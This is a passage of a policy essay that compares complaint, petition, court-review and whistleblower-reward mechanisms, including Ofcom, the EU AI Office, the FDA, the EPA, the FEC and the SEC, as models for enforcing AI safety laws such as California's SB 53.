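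Since January 1, 2026, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has run a newer version for online safety. The *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) replace the list of designated bodies with criteria, the first of which is that the organization represents users or the public. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the other criteria are that it is independent of the services Ofcom regulates, contributes regularly to public debate as an expert, and is likely to consider Ofcom's guidance. Money from a regulated company does not by itself disqualify an organization. A similar rule would matter in AI, where safety groups and developers sometimes share donors and former colleagues.

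Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organization qualifies to make a super-complaint under the Online Safety Act, and must explain its decision, according to a House of Lords debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2025). It has 15 days if the organization has qualified within the past five years. The complaint needs "current, objective and relevant evidence". Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released interim guidance on super-complaints under Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom will usually respond to an admissible complaint within 90 days, and that a complaint about a single company must explain why the case is especially important or affects many people. Complaints about the largest AI developers could probably meet that test.

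Ofcom issued its final guidance in February (Ofcom, *Statement and Guidance*, 2026). By July 16, it had received no super-complaints (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Organizations may still have been gathering evidence, or they may find it easier to call the regulator. There is not yet evidence that the system can deal with good complaints, because it received none of any kind in its first six months.

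### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

Articles 53 to 55 of the European Union's AI Act contain the main duties of developers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes frontier models. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

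Article 85 lets any person or organization complain about a breach of the Act, but the AI Office's online complaint form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The form covers AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A resident of Paris could therefore use it to complain about a chatbot, but not about the developer's failure to test the underlying model. Complainants must give their names, and the Act sets no deadline for a decision.

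Complaints about the models themselves come under Article 89(2), which is open only to "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on someone else's model. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, they must describe the facts, the provisions at issue and their reasons for suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants get a reference number, and the AI Office will tell them if their complaint is ineligible or outside its remit. The page gives no deadline and does not say that the Office will give reasons if it takes no action on an eligible complaint.

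If the complaint leads the Commission to open formal proceedings, the complainant gains one more right. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must let the complainant comment before it closes the proceedings. The rule doesn't help people whose complaints never lead to proceedings, though they most need an explanation.

Downstream providers know a lot about how models behave in use, but they depend on the companies they would be accusing. PPC Land points out that the developer may get access to the case file, which the Commission keeps for ten years after closing it. Few small companies will want their names in a file that their main supplier might read. To file a complaint, a watchdog group like the Midas Project would have to become a downstream provider, perhaps by releasing a simple tool built on the model it wanted to complain about. No one has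 tested whether the AI Office would accept that.

The scientific panel is better placed to judge a model. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs votes from a majority of the members. One third of the members can also authorize a request for a developer's internal documents, which the Commission can then demand on the panel's behalf.

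The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, far less than the NRC or Ofcom has, but the two weeks start only when it has all the information it wants. It must then decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding information or evaluating the model, and close the alert if it decides not to. Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, provides only that the Commission "may" act.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the AI Office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for a developer's documents. Oddly, it doesn't require reasons when the office closes an alert about a dangerous model. The drafters may have assumed that the office would explain itself informally to experts it works with every week. Still, 31 independent specialists who think a model is dangerous have a stronger claim to written reasons than almost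 any petitioner in Britain or the United States.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Some asked about safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, a gap officials could see for themselves. As far as is publicly known, no complaint or alert prompted the requests, and the panel had not issued an alert by the end of November.

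### California's public reporting channel

SB 53 gives the public something like a petition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services must create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, alongside the reports developers must file. Under the statute, the office must review the developers' reports but "may" review the public's, and nobody has to reply to the person who sent one.

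The channel also covers only critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It therefore excludes complaints that a developer skipped a promised safeguard, like the Midas Project's unanswered complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Office of Emergency Services cannot sue. It may pass reports to other state agencies, but a report from the public might never reach the attorney general.

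An Illinois House bill, separate from the SB 315 that became law, would have fixed the last problem. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Didech) would have had the attorney general run the reporting channel. Members of the public would have had to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified and a short description. However, the section on reporting does not require the office to reply. California's legislators could easily add that duty by requiring the attorney general to acknowledge each report of a suspected violation and to say within 90 days whether the office will investigate and, if not, why.

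### How drug companies misused petitions

A duty to answer petitions can attract abuse, as happened at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the agency to take or refrain from some action. Brand-name drug companies used these petitions against generic competitors. When another company applied to sell a cheap copy of a drug, the brand-name company would ask the FDA to require more tests before approving it, and the FDA might delay approval while it prepared its reply.

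A drugmaker could profit from filing even a weak petition. Suppose a drug earns its maker an extra $1 million for every day without a generic competitor, and a petition costs $500,000 to prepare. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-day delay is then worth $1 million, twice the cost.

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, has measured the practice in two studies. In 2012 he and Daryl Wander found that brand-name companies had filed 68 percent of the drug petitions they examined from the previous decade, mostly against generics, and that the FDA had denied about four in five of those. His 2016 study with Carl Minniti covered petitions against pending generic applications between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92 percent of them, and the FDA denied 92 percent. Companies filed 39 percent of the petitions within six months of the date a patent or other exclusive right was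 due to expire, and the FDA denied almost all of these.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove abuse, since the NRC refuses nearly all petitioners too. Who filed and when is better evidence. A company with a genuine safety worry about a copy of its drug has little reason to wait to file until its monopoly is about to end.

In 2007 Congress tried to stop the practice by barring the FDA from delaying a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency must answer such petitions within 150 days (180 before 2012). Petitioners must certify when they learned the information they rely on and disclose anyone paying them to file. The agency may also deny a petition at once if its main purpose was delay and it raises no valid issue on its face, though officials can rarely be sure of a company's purpose. Carrier's second study covers the years after these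 rules took effect, so the rules had not removed the incentive to file, although they probably reduced what a petition could achieve.

Punishing the companies afterward has proved difficult. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission accused ViroPharma of making 43 filings with the FDA and bringing three court cases to protect its antibiotic Vancocin from generic competition. The courts dismissed the case because the law the commission sued under covered only violations that were under way or about to happen, and generics had reached the market in 2012. They did not decide whether the filings were abusive.

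A petition under SB 53 could not delay a competitor in this way, because developers don't need the state's approval to release a model. Legislators would need to preserve this by providing that a pending petition never suspends a release. The risk is somewhat greater in Europe, where the Commission can order interim measures against a developer in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. A downstream provider may also be the developer's competitor, since many companies both build their own models and use others'.

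Rivals could still use petitions to start an investigation or create bad publicity. Frontier developers already ask for investigations of their rivals, as OpenAI did in April 2026 when it asked two attorneys general to investigate Musk. A duty to answer would oblige the office to spend time on such requests. The disclosure rule from drug law would help by showing the public when a rival was paying for a petition. The office could also publish its refusals, which would name any company that filed weak petitions against its competitors.

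### Do reasons change what an enforcer does?

Nobody has good evidence on whether these petitions cause enforcers to act. The NRC promised in 2003 to assess its petition process periodically, but the Inspector General's auditors found no sign that it had. The British examples show that enforcers sometimes act after a complaint, but not that the complaint caused the action.

The effect of a duty to answer petitions probably depends on why the enforcer was not acting. An office that had overlooked a breach will learn about it, because the duty makes someone read the petition. An office that is short of specialists will have to divert some of them to writing replies, perhaps away from more serious cases that no petitioner knows about. An attorney general who dislikes the law can still refuse in writing. The explanation might embarrass the office, but only if journalists or legislators care about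 it.

Written reasons are useful even when the enforcer refuses to act. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a written answer from the attorney general would have shown every frontier developer, without a trial, how the state reads an ambiguous safety framework. If the office had sided with OpenAI, legislators could have decided whether they wanted the law to work that way. But a hurried refusal could settle the lenient reading for years, and other developers would rely on it.

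A full answer might reveal a weakness in a company's security or warn it of a coming investigation, so an attorney general could publish a short answer and give a fuller one to a legislative committee in confidence. The NRC similarly leaves sensitive petitions out of its public status reports. The attorney general could also postpone an answer during an investigation, but would have to set a new date so that "we cannot comment" did not become the standard reply.

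Deadlines are the hardest part to enforce. In a sample of four NRC petitions, the auditors found that staff missed several of the agency's own targets by 7 to 56 days. The petitioners had no way to enforce those targets. An attorney general who never answered would also face no penalty, unless the law let the petitioner ask a judge to order a reply.

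## Petitions backed by a court

Legislators who want courts to review an enforcer's refusal to act on a petition have to authorize that review expressly, because American judges ordinarily won't hear challenges to such refusals.

### The presumption against review

The rule comes from *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case about lethal injection. Prisoners facing execution in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the FDA to stop the states from using drugs the agency had never approved for executions. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that judges must presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Judges can review such a decision only if Congress has shown that it wants to limit the agency's discretion and has "provided meaningful standards for defining the limits of that discretion".

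The Court reasoned that an agency deciding whether to act weighs its chance of winning, its budget and its other priorities, and that judges know less about these than the agency does. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* gives two further reasons from the opinion. When an agency acts, a judge can at least check whether it exceeded its powers. And a refusal to enforce resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive branch.

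Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose, but he disagreed that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. According to ELR's summary of *Heckler v. Chaney*, he would have let judges overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, and he expected most refusals to pass that test. If his view had prevailed, petitioners could have gone to court without special legislation, though they would rarely have won.

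The presumption covers refusals to enforce existing law. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, contrasts *Heckler* with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court did review an agency's refusal to make a rule. An agency's failure to answer a petition is hard to challenge whether the petition seeks enforcement or a rule. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to make the Federal Communications Commission answer a petition about its news distortion policy because the petitioners had not shown that they lacked other adequate means of relief, according to Law360's *D.C. Circ. Denies Bid To Force FCC Action On News Policy*.

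*Heckler* interprets federal law and does not bind state courts. But SB 53 contains no criteria for when California's attorney general should sue, so a state judge would have little basis for reviewing a refusal to sue, and the Glendale residents' case suggests that California's courts review the office's choices lightly. A state that wanted a court backstop would have to put both the petitioner's right to sue and the test the judge should apply in the statute. Three existing laws give judges progressively stronger powers.

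### Reviewing the refusal: European privacy complaints

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Under Article 77, people who think a company has misused their personal data can complain to a supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the regulation in the place where they live or work, or where the breach occurred. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell them the outcome. Under Article 78, they can challenge its binding decisions in court, and can sue the authority if it does not handle the complaint or does not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months.

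Two people in Germany had gone through insolvency, and courts had released them from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register deletes records of such releases after six months, but Schufa, the country's main credit agency, kept them for three years. The two asked Schufa to delete the records, and when it refused, they complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which sided with Schufa. In court, the authority argued that the right to complain under Article 77 of the GDPR was like a right of petition, so a judge could check only that the authority had looked into the complaint and sent an answer.

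The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22. It held that decisions on complaints are subject to full judicial review, covering every relevant question of fact and law. It also held that Schufa could not keep the entries longer than the public register did. On the same day, in case C-634/21, it ruled that a Schufa credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely on it heavily. That case also began with a complaint that the Hessian authority had rejected. If complainants had not had the right to challenge refusals in court, the authority's lenient reading of the law would probably have stood in both disputes.

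Even under full review, the authority keeps some discretion over the remedy. In case C-768/21, decided in September 2024, an employee of a savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The Hessian authority took no action, and the customer sued to make it fine the bank. The Court of Justice held that an authority that finds a breach need not impose a fine or use its other corrective powers if doing so is not necessary to fix the problem and ensure compliance. It suggested that such cases would be exceptional, for instance when the company had acted promptly to end the breach and prevent a repeat.

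The judge therefore decides whether the company broke the law, and the authority decides what to do about it, within limits that the judge can enforce. A similar division would suit the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A judge could have ruled on whether OpenAI had read its safety framework correctly and left the attorney general to decide whether any breach deserved a penalty.

But the European right belongs to the people whose data is at stake. Nonprofits can represent them, and some countries let nonprofits complain on their own initiative. A skipped safety test usually does not concern any particular person, so an AI law would have to say which outsiders could go to court.

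The process is also slow. The two Schufa complainants obtained their discharges in December 2020 and March 2021, and the ruling came at about the time their three-year entries were due to be deleted anyway. The case mattered more to other people, because Schufa cut its retention period to six months that spring while the case was pending.

### Deciding afresh: toxic chemicals

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, lets any person petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to begin the process of issuing a rule or order. Petitioners have asked the agency to ban chemicals, order tests and require companies to report data. They cannot use section 21 to make the EPA punish a company for breaking an existing rule, so the section is only a partial model for SB 53.

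The agency has 90 days to answer. If it refuses, it must publish its reasons, and the petitioner has 60 days to sue, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). If it does not answer, the petitioner can sue within 60 days after the 90-day period ends. For a petition seeking a new rule, the judge considers the matter afresh, without deferring to the agency. The petitioner must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If the petitioner wins, the court orders the agency to begin a proceeding, but the agency still writes the rule.

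EPA's *TSCA Section 21* lists 41 petitions filed between September 2007 and January 2026. The agency refused 27 and granted 7 in whole or in part. Petitioners withdrew 5, and one has no recorded outcome. The agency answered the remaining petition, on formaldehyde, with a research program, a response that is hard to classify. Roughly a fifth of the petitions with a clear answer succeeded, compared with none of the 38 nuclear petitions in the NRC audit.

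The possibility of a lawsuit may explain some of the difference, but politics explains more. All seven grants came under Presidents Obama and Biden, whose officials clearly decided 25 petitions. Under President Trump, the agency refused all eight that it decided, though the Biden administration reversed one of those refusals, on a petition for tests of 54 chemicals from a North Carolina plant. The threat of a fresh trial does not seem to have made the hostile administration decide petitions as the sympathetic ones did.

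Granting a petition does not guarantee a rule, either. In August 2010 the agency granted a petition to collect unpublished safety studies on cadmium in consumer products. It issued the rule in December 2012, but eleven days later it announced that it was withdrawing the rule because companies were confused about its scope. In October 2009 the agency agreed to revisit its standards for lead dust in homes. It had still not proposed new ones in December 2017, when a federal appeals court found the delay unreasonable and gave it 90 days to propose them.

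The North Carolina petitioners found another gap. EPA said it was granting their petition, but its first test orders would provide data on only 30 of the 54 chemicals. The petitioners sued, arguing that this amounted to a denial. The federal courts dismissed the case, and the appeals court explained in 2024 that section 21 lets petitioners sue over a denial but not over a grant they consider inadequate.

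### The fluoride case

The fluoride case is an example of a court deciding a petition afresh. On November 23, 2016, Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and other groups petitioned the agency to ban fluoridation chemicals from drinking water, arguing that the chemicals harm the developing brain. The agency refused 86 days later, and the groups sued in San Francisco.

Judge Edward Chen held a trial in June 2020. He then paused the case to wait for a scientific review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body. He held a second trial in early 2024 and ruled for the groups that September.

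Chen relied on the agency's own method for assessing risk. Even the most cautious estimate in evidence put the harmful level of fluoride at 4 milligrams per liter. The agency's default practice is to keep exposure at least ten times lower than the harmful level, to allow for differences between people. That gives a safe level of 0.4 milligrams per liter, below the 0.7 that American utilities aim for. Chen found enough risk to oblige the agency to respond, though he stressed that he had not found with certainty that fluoridated water causes harm. He let the agency choose its response, which could be anything from a warning label to a ban.

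The Biden administration appealed in January 2025, and the Trump administration continued the appeal (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). It did so even though Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a prominent critic of fluoridation. An agency may resist a judge's control over its agenda even when senior officials like the outcome.

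On May 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out Chen's judgment in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), holding that he had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case". Both sides had agreed not to use the toxicology review at the first trial and had later asked him to decide on the evidence from that trial, but he had insisted on seeing the review. The court explained that an American judge decides on the facts that the parties choose to present and does not investigate for himself. It sent the case back for him to rule on the first trial's evidence alone.

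The narrow ruling did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter is an unreasonable risk, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes. The judges left it to Chen to reconsider whether the groups had standing. The EPA contends that the only relevant plaintiff lives where the water naturally contains fluoride, according to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water*. In August 2026, Food & Water Watch (2026) asked the Supreme Court for 60 more days to petition for review.

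Nine and a half years after the petition, there was still no final answer, and Chen was under orders to decide a scientific question on evidence from 2020, excluding newer studies however important. Old evidence may be tolerable for fluoride, which does not change, but a six-year-old record about a frontier model would describe a product its maker had long ago replaced. German administrative judges, who hear the GDPR cases from Hesse, must investigate the facts themselves. An American state that wanted a judge to decide an AI safety dispute afresh could provide for a court-appointed expert and allow updated evidence, so that the judge would not have to improvise.

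### When inaction opens a private suit

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits and disclosure rules for money in federal elections. It has six seats, at most three of which can belong to one party, and it needs four votes to investigate or penalize anyone. Congress expected the two parties to check each other and anticipated that they might also block each other. Under 52 U.S.C. 30109(a)(8), a complainant can eventually sue the alleged violator directly.

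Judge Wilkins of the D.C. Circuit, who wrote the opinion in *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission*, describes the FEC's complaint process (Wilkins 2026). Any person can file a complaint, and the FEC has 120 days to act on it. If it doesn't, an aggrieved complainant can ask a federal court in Washington to declare the delay "contrary to law". A complainant can also challenge a dismissal within 60 days. If the court finds for the complainant, it may give the FEC 30 days to comply. If the FEC still doesn't comply, the complainant may sue the alleged violator in their own name to remedy the violation.

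Few other enforcers face the risk that a complainant can proceed without them. But the 120-day limit is less strict than it looks. Judges generally ask whether a longer delay was reasonable, given the seriousness of the allegation and the FEC's resources, and the statute provides only that they "may" issue the declaration and the order.

The Giffords case took much longer than the statute suggests. In 2018 Giffords, a group that works against gun violence, and the Campaign Legal Center filed four complaints alleging that entities linked to the National Rifle Association (NRA) had illegally coordinated spending with candidates. Giffords sued the FEC in April 2019. The FEC then could not vote for 16 months in 2019 and 2020 because it lacked a quorum. In February 2021, a motion to find reason to believe that the NRA entities had broken the law failed, with three commissioners in favor, two against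 and one recused. A motion to close the files also failed.

In September 2021, the judge found that the FEC had "unreasonably delayed its consideration" of the complaints, according to the FEC's summary. He gave it 30 days to act. The FEC made no decision in that time, and Giffords sued the NRA on November 2. The fastest route under the statute takes 150 days plus the judge's time, but Giffords needed more than three years. The dispute over whether it had been entitled to sue was still before the D.C. Circuit in 2026. That September, the court dismissed the NRA's appeal because the NRA had never properly joined the case against the FEC.

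In 2012 Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the American Action Network, a conservative nonprofit, should have registered as a political committee and disclosed its donors. The FEC dismissed the complaint, and in 2016 a judge found the dismissal contrary to law. The FEC dismissed the complaint again, and the judge ruled against the agency again in 2018. When the FEC did not respond within 30 days, CREW sued the nonprofit. The judge dismissed that suit in 2022, ten years after the complaint, because the D.C. Circuit had since changed the rules.

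### How discretion and deadlock defeat the FEC rule

The D.C. Circuit decided two cases brought by CREW, *CHGO* in 2018 and *New Models* in 2021, which are usually called by the names of the groups CREW had complained about. When the FEC dismisses a complaint after a split vote, the commissioners who voted against enforcement explain why, and judges treat their explanation as the FEC's. The court held that if those commissioners rely on prosecutorial discretion, meaning a choice not to pursue a case whatever its merits, no judge can review the dismissal. In *New Models*, nearly all of their explanation was legal analysis, but the court held that a brief mention of discretion was enough to prevent review.

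When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *New Models*, in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC*, Judge Neomi Rao defended the result, arguing that courts cannot review enforcement discretion that Congress has committed to an executive agency. CREW's *FEC's failure to enforce the law must be able to be challenged* disagrees, arguing that the rulings give a partisan minority of commissioners a "superpower" to kill any enforcement matter.

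Both sides can claim support from *Heckler*. Congress plainly wanted judges to review the FEC's refusals, which favors CREW, but Rao has a point that "contrary to law" is a poor standard for judging whether an agency spent its money sensibly. As a matter of design, CREW has the better argument, because a right to challenge dismissals means little if the officials who write them can block review by adding a phrase.

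In January 2024 a panel applied the same approach to two complaints about Senator Rick Scott and New Republican, a political committee. According to the FEC's summary of *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*, the panel refused to review the first dismissal, in which the commissioners had cited the expense of an investigation and their backlog. It reviewed and upheld the second, which rested on legal conclusions. The full court set the ruling aside that October to rehear the case, and heard argument in February 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* (2026) criticizes the delay since then, with no opinion issued by July 2026.

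A deadlock can also stop a private suit. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected the Campaign Legal Center's suit against 45Committee, a political group, because the FEC had voted on the complaint, even though the vote failed. The NRA relies on that ruling in its *Reply to opposition to motion re 90 Motion for Relief from Judgment* (2025) to argue that the FEC "acted" on Giffords's complaints when it split in February 2021, and that the private suit therefore should never have started.

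Commissioners on both sides can exploit these rules. Those who oppose a case can close it and cite discretion. Those who favor it can refuse to close the file, which leaves the complaint open and may let the complainant sue for delay. CREW reports that the NRA and its supporters, including the federal government, say the second tactic "weaponized" the process. Their objection has some force, since Congress required four votes to pursue anyone. But Congress also created the private suit for cases in which the FEC failed to act, and commissioners who keep a file open use the rules much as their opponents do.

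### What happened when the FEC lost its quorum

The FEC has had too few commissioners to vote since Allen Dickerson resigned at the end of April 2025. Another commissioner had left in January, and Trump had removed a third, Ellen Weintraub, who called the removal illegal. A fourth left in October, leaving two. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the year before it lost the ability to vote, and none since. Its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. When two members of Congress asked the FEC to help stop AI chatbots from misinforming voters, one of the remaining commissioners replied that it "cannot proceed".

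The court backstop ought to be most useful when the FEC lacks a quorum. The commission then can't vote, so it can't deadlock or invoke discretion, and it fails to act. CREW's *There's a silver lining to a paralyzed FEC* argues that complainants can therefore get the court orders they need to sue violators themselves. The FEC also can't authorize its lawyers to defend such cases without a quorum, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum*, a note on an earlier lapse.

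But a judge may think it unfair or pointless to order an agency to do what it cannot do. In suits over a dismissal and over delay, the FEC has told the judges that it has no quorum, in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2025) and a second notice with the same title (2026). During the 2019–20 lapse, the judge in the Giffords case waited until the FEC had a quorum again. Meanwhile, the five-year time limit on enforcement keeps running, and NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) warns that the FEC may never rule on some cases.

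On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the FEC on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). If the full Senate confirms them and both remaining Democrats stay, the FEC will have exactly four members, and every enforcement vote would have to be unanimous. Complainants could have more difficulty with the new FEC than with the paralyzed one, because the new one would be able to deadlock.

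An attorney general cannot lose a quorum or split three to three, so a private suit triggered by inaction would be simpler under SB 53. The office could still lack the money or staff to answer a petition, and the legislature would have to decide whether that excuses a missed deadline. If it does, private suits would be unavailable when the public most needs them, but if it doesn't, legislators who want more private suits could get them by cutting the office's budget.

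### Time, cost and the cheap way out

The table compares the three designs on the points that matter most for an AI law.

| | GDPR complaint | Section 21 petition | FEC complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer's deadline | News of progress or outcome within 3 months | 90 days | 120 days |
| What the judge decides | Whether the refusal was right in fact and law | Whether the chemical is an unreasonable risk | Whether the dismissal or delay was contrary to law |
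| What a winning petitioner gets | A new decision by the authority | An order to start a proceeding | 30 days for the FEC to comply, then a private suit |
| Time taken in a leading case | About 3 years (Schufa) | 9½ years, unfinished (fluoride) | More than 3 years to reach the private suit (Giffords) |

None of these is quick enough to stop the release of a model. A petition could still settle what a safety framework requires before the company's next release, if the judge took months rather than years. The simplest way to save time is to limit the judge to the documents the enforcer had when it refused the petition. The fluoride case might have ended in 2018 under that limit, but the agency would have had the advantage of choosing which documents to collect.

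The type of review also determines how much staff time a backstop takes from the enforcer. Suppose an attorney general refuses 16 petitions a year and a quarter of the petitioners sue. If each case takes 500 hours because the judge reads only the existing file, the four cases need about one full-time lawyer. If each takes 5,000 hours because the judge holds a trial with experts, they need about eleven. An office with three AI specialists could not handle that workload and would be tempted to grant weak petitions to avoid trials. Section 21 partly addresses this problem by allowing the judge to let the agency postpone action if it is dealing with greater risks and lacks the resources to do both.

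Judges who defer to the enforcer on technical questions make cases cheaper but give weaker protection against a captured enforcer. The European approach of reviewing everything is hard on the judge if the dispute is about whether a model has long-range autonomy. Under SB 53, it would probably be sensible for judges to defer on measurement but not on interpretation. A judge can decide what a framework commits a developer to do as well as any official can. The judge could accept the attorney general's finding on whether a model crossed a technical threshold if the office had examined the test results and explained its conclusion.

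An enforcer can often avoid court review without addressing the petition's merits. Under the GDPR, an authority may be able to avoid a suit over its silence by sending regular letters saying that the investigation continues. The privacy group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the Irish authority announced its decisions in January 2023. The EU has since adopted a regulation that, from 2027, limits most cross-border investigations to 15 months, with an extension for complex ones.

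Cheap settlements are a bigger problem, because they look like enforcement. FEC complainants can sue when the agency dismisses a complaint or fails to act, but not when it negotiates a small penalty. Similarly, an attorney general could accept $50,000 and a promise to do better from a developer that had skipped a test, and the petitioner could not challenge the settlement. In Ireland, a complaint lapses if the company reaches an amicable resolution with the person who made it, so a company can end a case by satisfying one customer.

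A legislature could close most of these gaps by defining what counts as an answer. The attorney general would have to decide by a fixed deadline whether the company broke the law, and only then state whether the office would act. Opening an investigation would extend the deadline once, by a set number of months, and missing the deadline would count as a refusal. The office would publish a draft of any settlement, and the petitioner could ask a judge to reject one that left the breach in place. An attorney general could still find a breach and decline to punish it, as the Hessian authority did with the savings bank, but would have to say so publicly, giving customers and insurers a finding they could use.

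## Whistleblower rewards paid by the state

Petitioners and private plaintiffs can act only on breaches they know about. Whistleblower rewards are meant to encourage employees to report breaches that outsiders can't see. A whistleblower can earn a share of the penalty but, unlike a relator, has no say over whether a case goes ahead.

The usual American model is the whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. Congress created the program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

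### How the SEC program works

Anyone can send the SEC a tip about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the conditions for an award. The tipster must volunteer information from their own knowledge or analysis before the SEC asks for it, and the information must lead to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays the tipster 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. In 2025 one whistleblower earned an award but received nothing at the time because the SEC had not yet collected any of the penalty.

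A tipster who files through a lawyer can stay anonymous, even to the SEC, but must give a name before collecting an award. Tipsters can appeal a denied claim to a federal court, but they can't contest the size of an award within the 10 to 30 percent range.

If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent. Otherwise it considers how much the information mattered and how much the whistleblower helped. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In fiscal year 2025 it reduced four awards for involvement and eight for delay.

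A whistleblower's help after the original tip can be as useful as the tip itself. One whistleblower that year explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified witnesses and documents, and helped draft subpoenas. An employee could have told California's lawyers what to ask for when, by their account, OpenAI answered their subpoenas with old blog posts and redacted documents.

A weak tip also costs a company much less than a weak lawsuit. The company doesn't have to respond unless the SEC investigates, and it can't pay the tipster to drop the case, because the tipster doesn't control it. A company can still try to buy an employee's silence beforehand, for example with a severance agreement, so SEC rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting to the agency.

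### Awards, serial tipsters and secrecy

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. It denied awards to 275 others, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. The year before, it had awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

The totals swing widely because a few huge awards dominate them. The largest, $279 million to a whistleblower who reported the telecoms company Ericsson, was more than the SEC awarded in all of fiscal 2024 (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex*). The agency's attitude may matter too. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it denied all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*), though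 the denials may not mean much because a government shutdown took up nearly half of that quarter. By August, the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people (Wang 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The same two had sent about 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the SEC received about 11,000 in 2024, the same as in 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. That number rose to about 15,000 in 2025.

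The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. This rule protects the staff who decide on awards better than the staff who read tips, because someone who sends thousands of useless tips without claiming an award doesn't break it.

Private lawyers help sort the tips. A lawyer who works for a share of the award has no reason to take a hopeless tip, so the SEC can treat a lawyer's involvement as a sign of quality. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, studied this system using public-records requests. He found that tipsters with lawyers did much better than those without, and that lawyers with previous clients in the program did better than newcomers.

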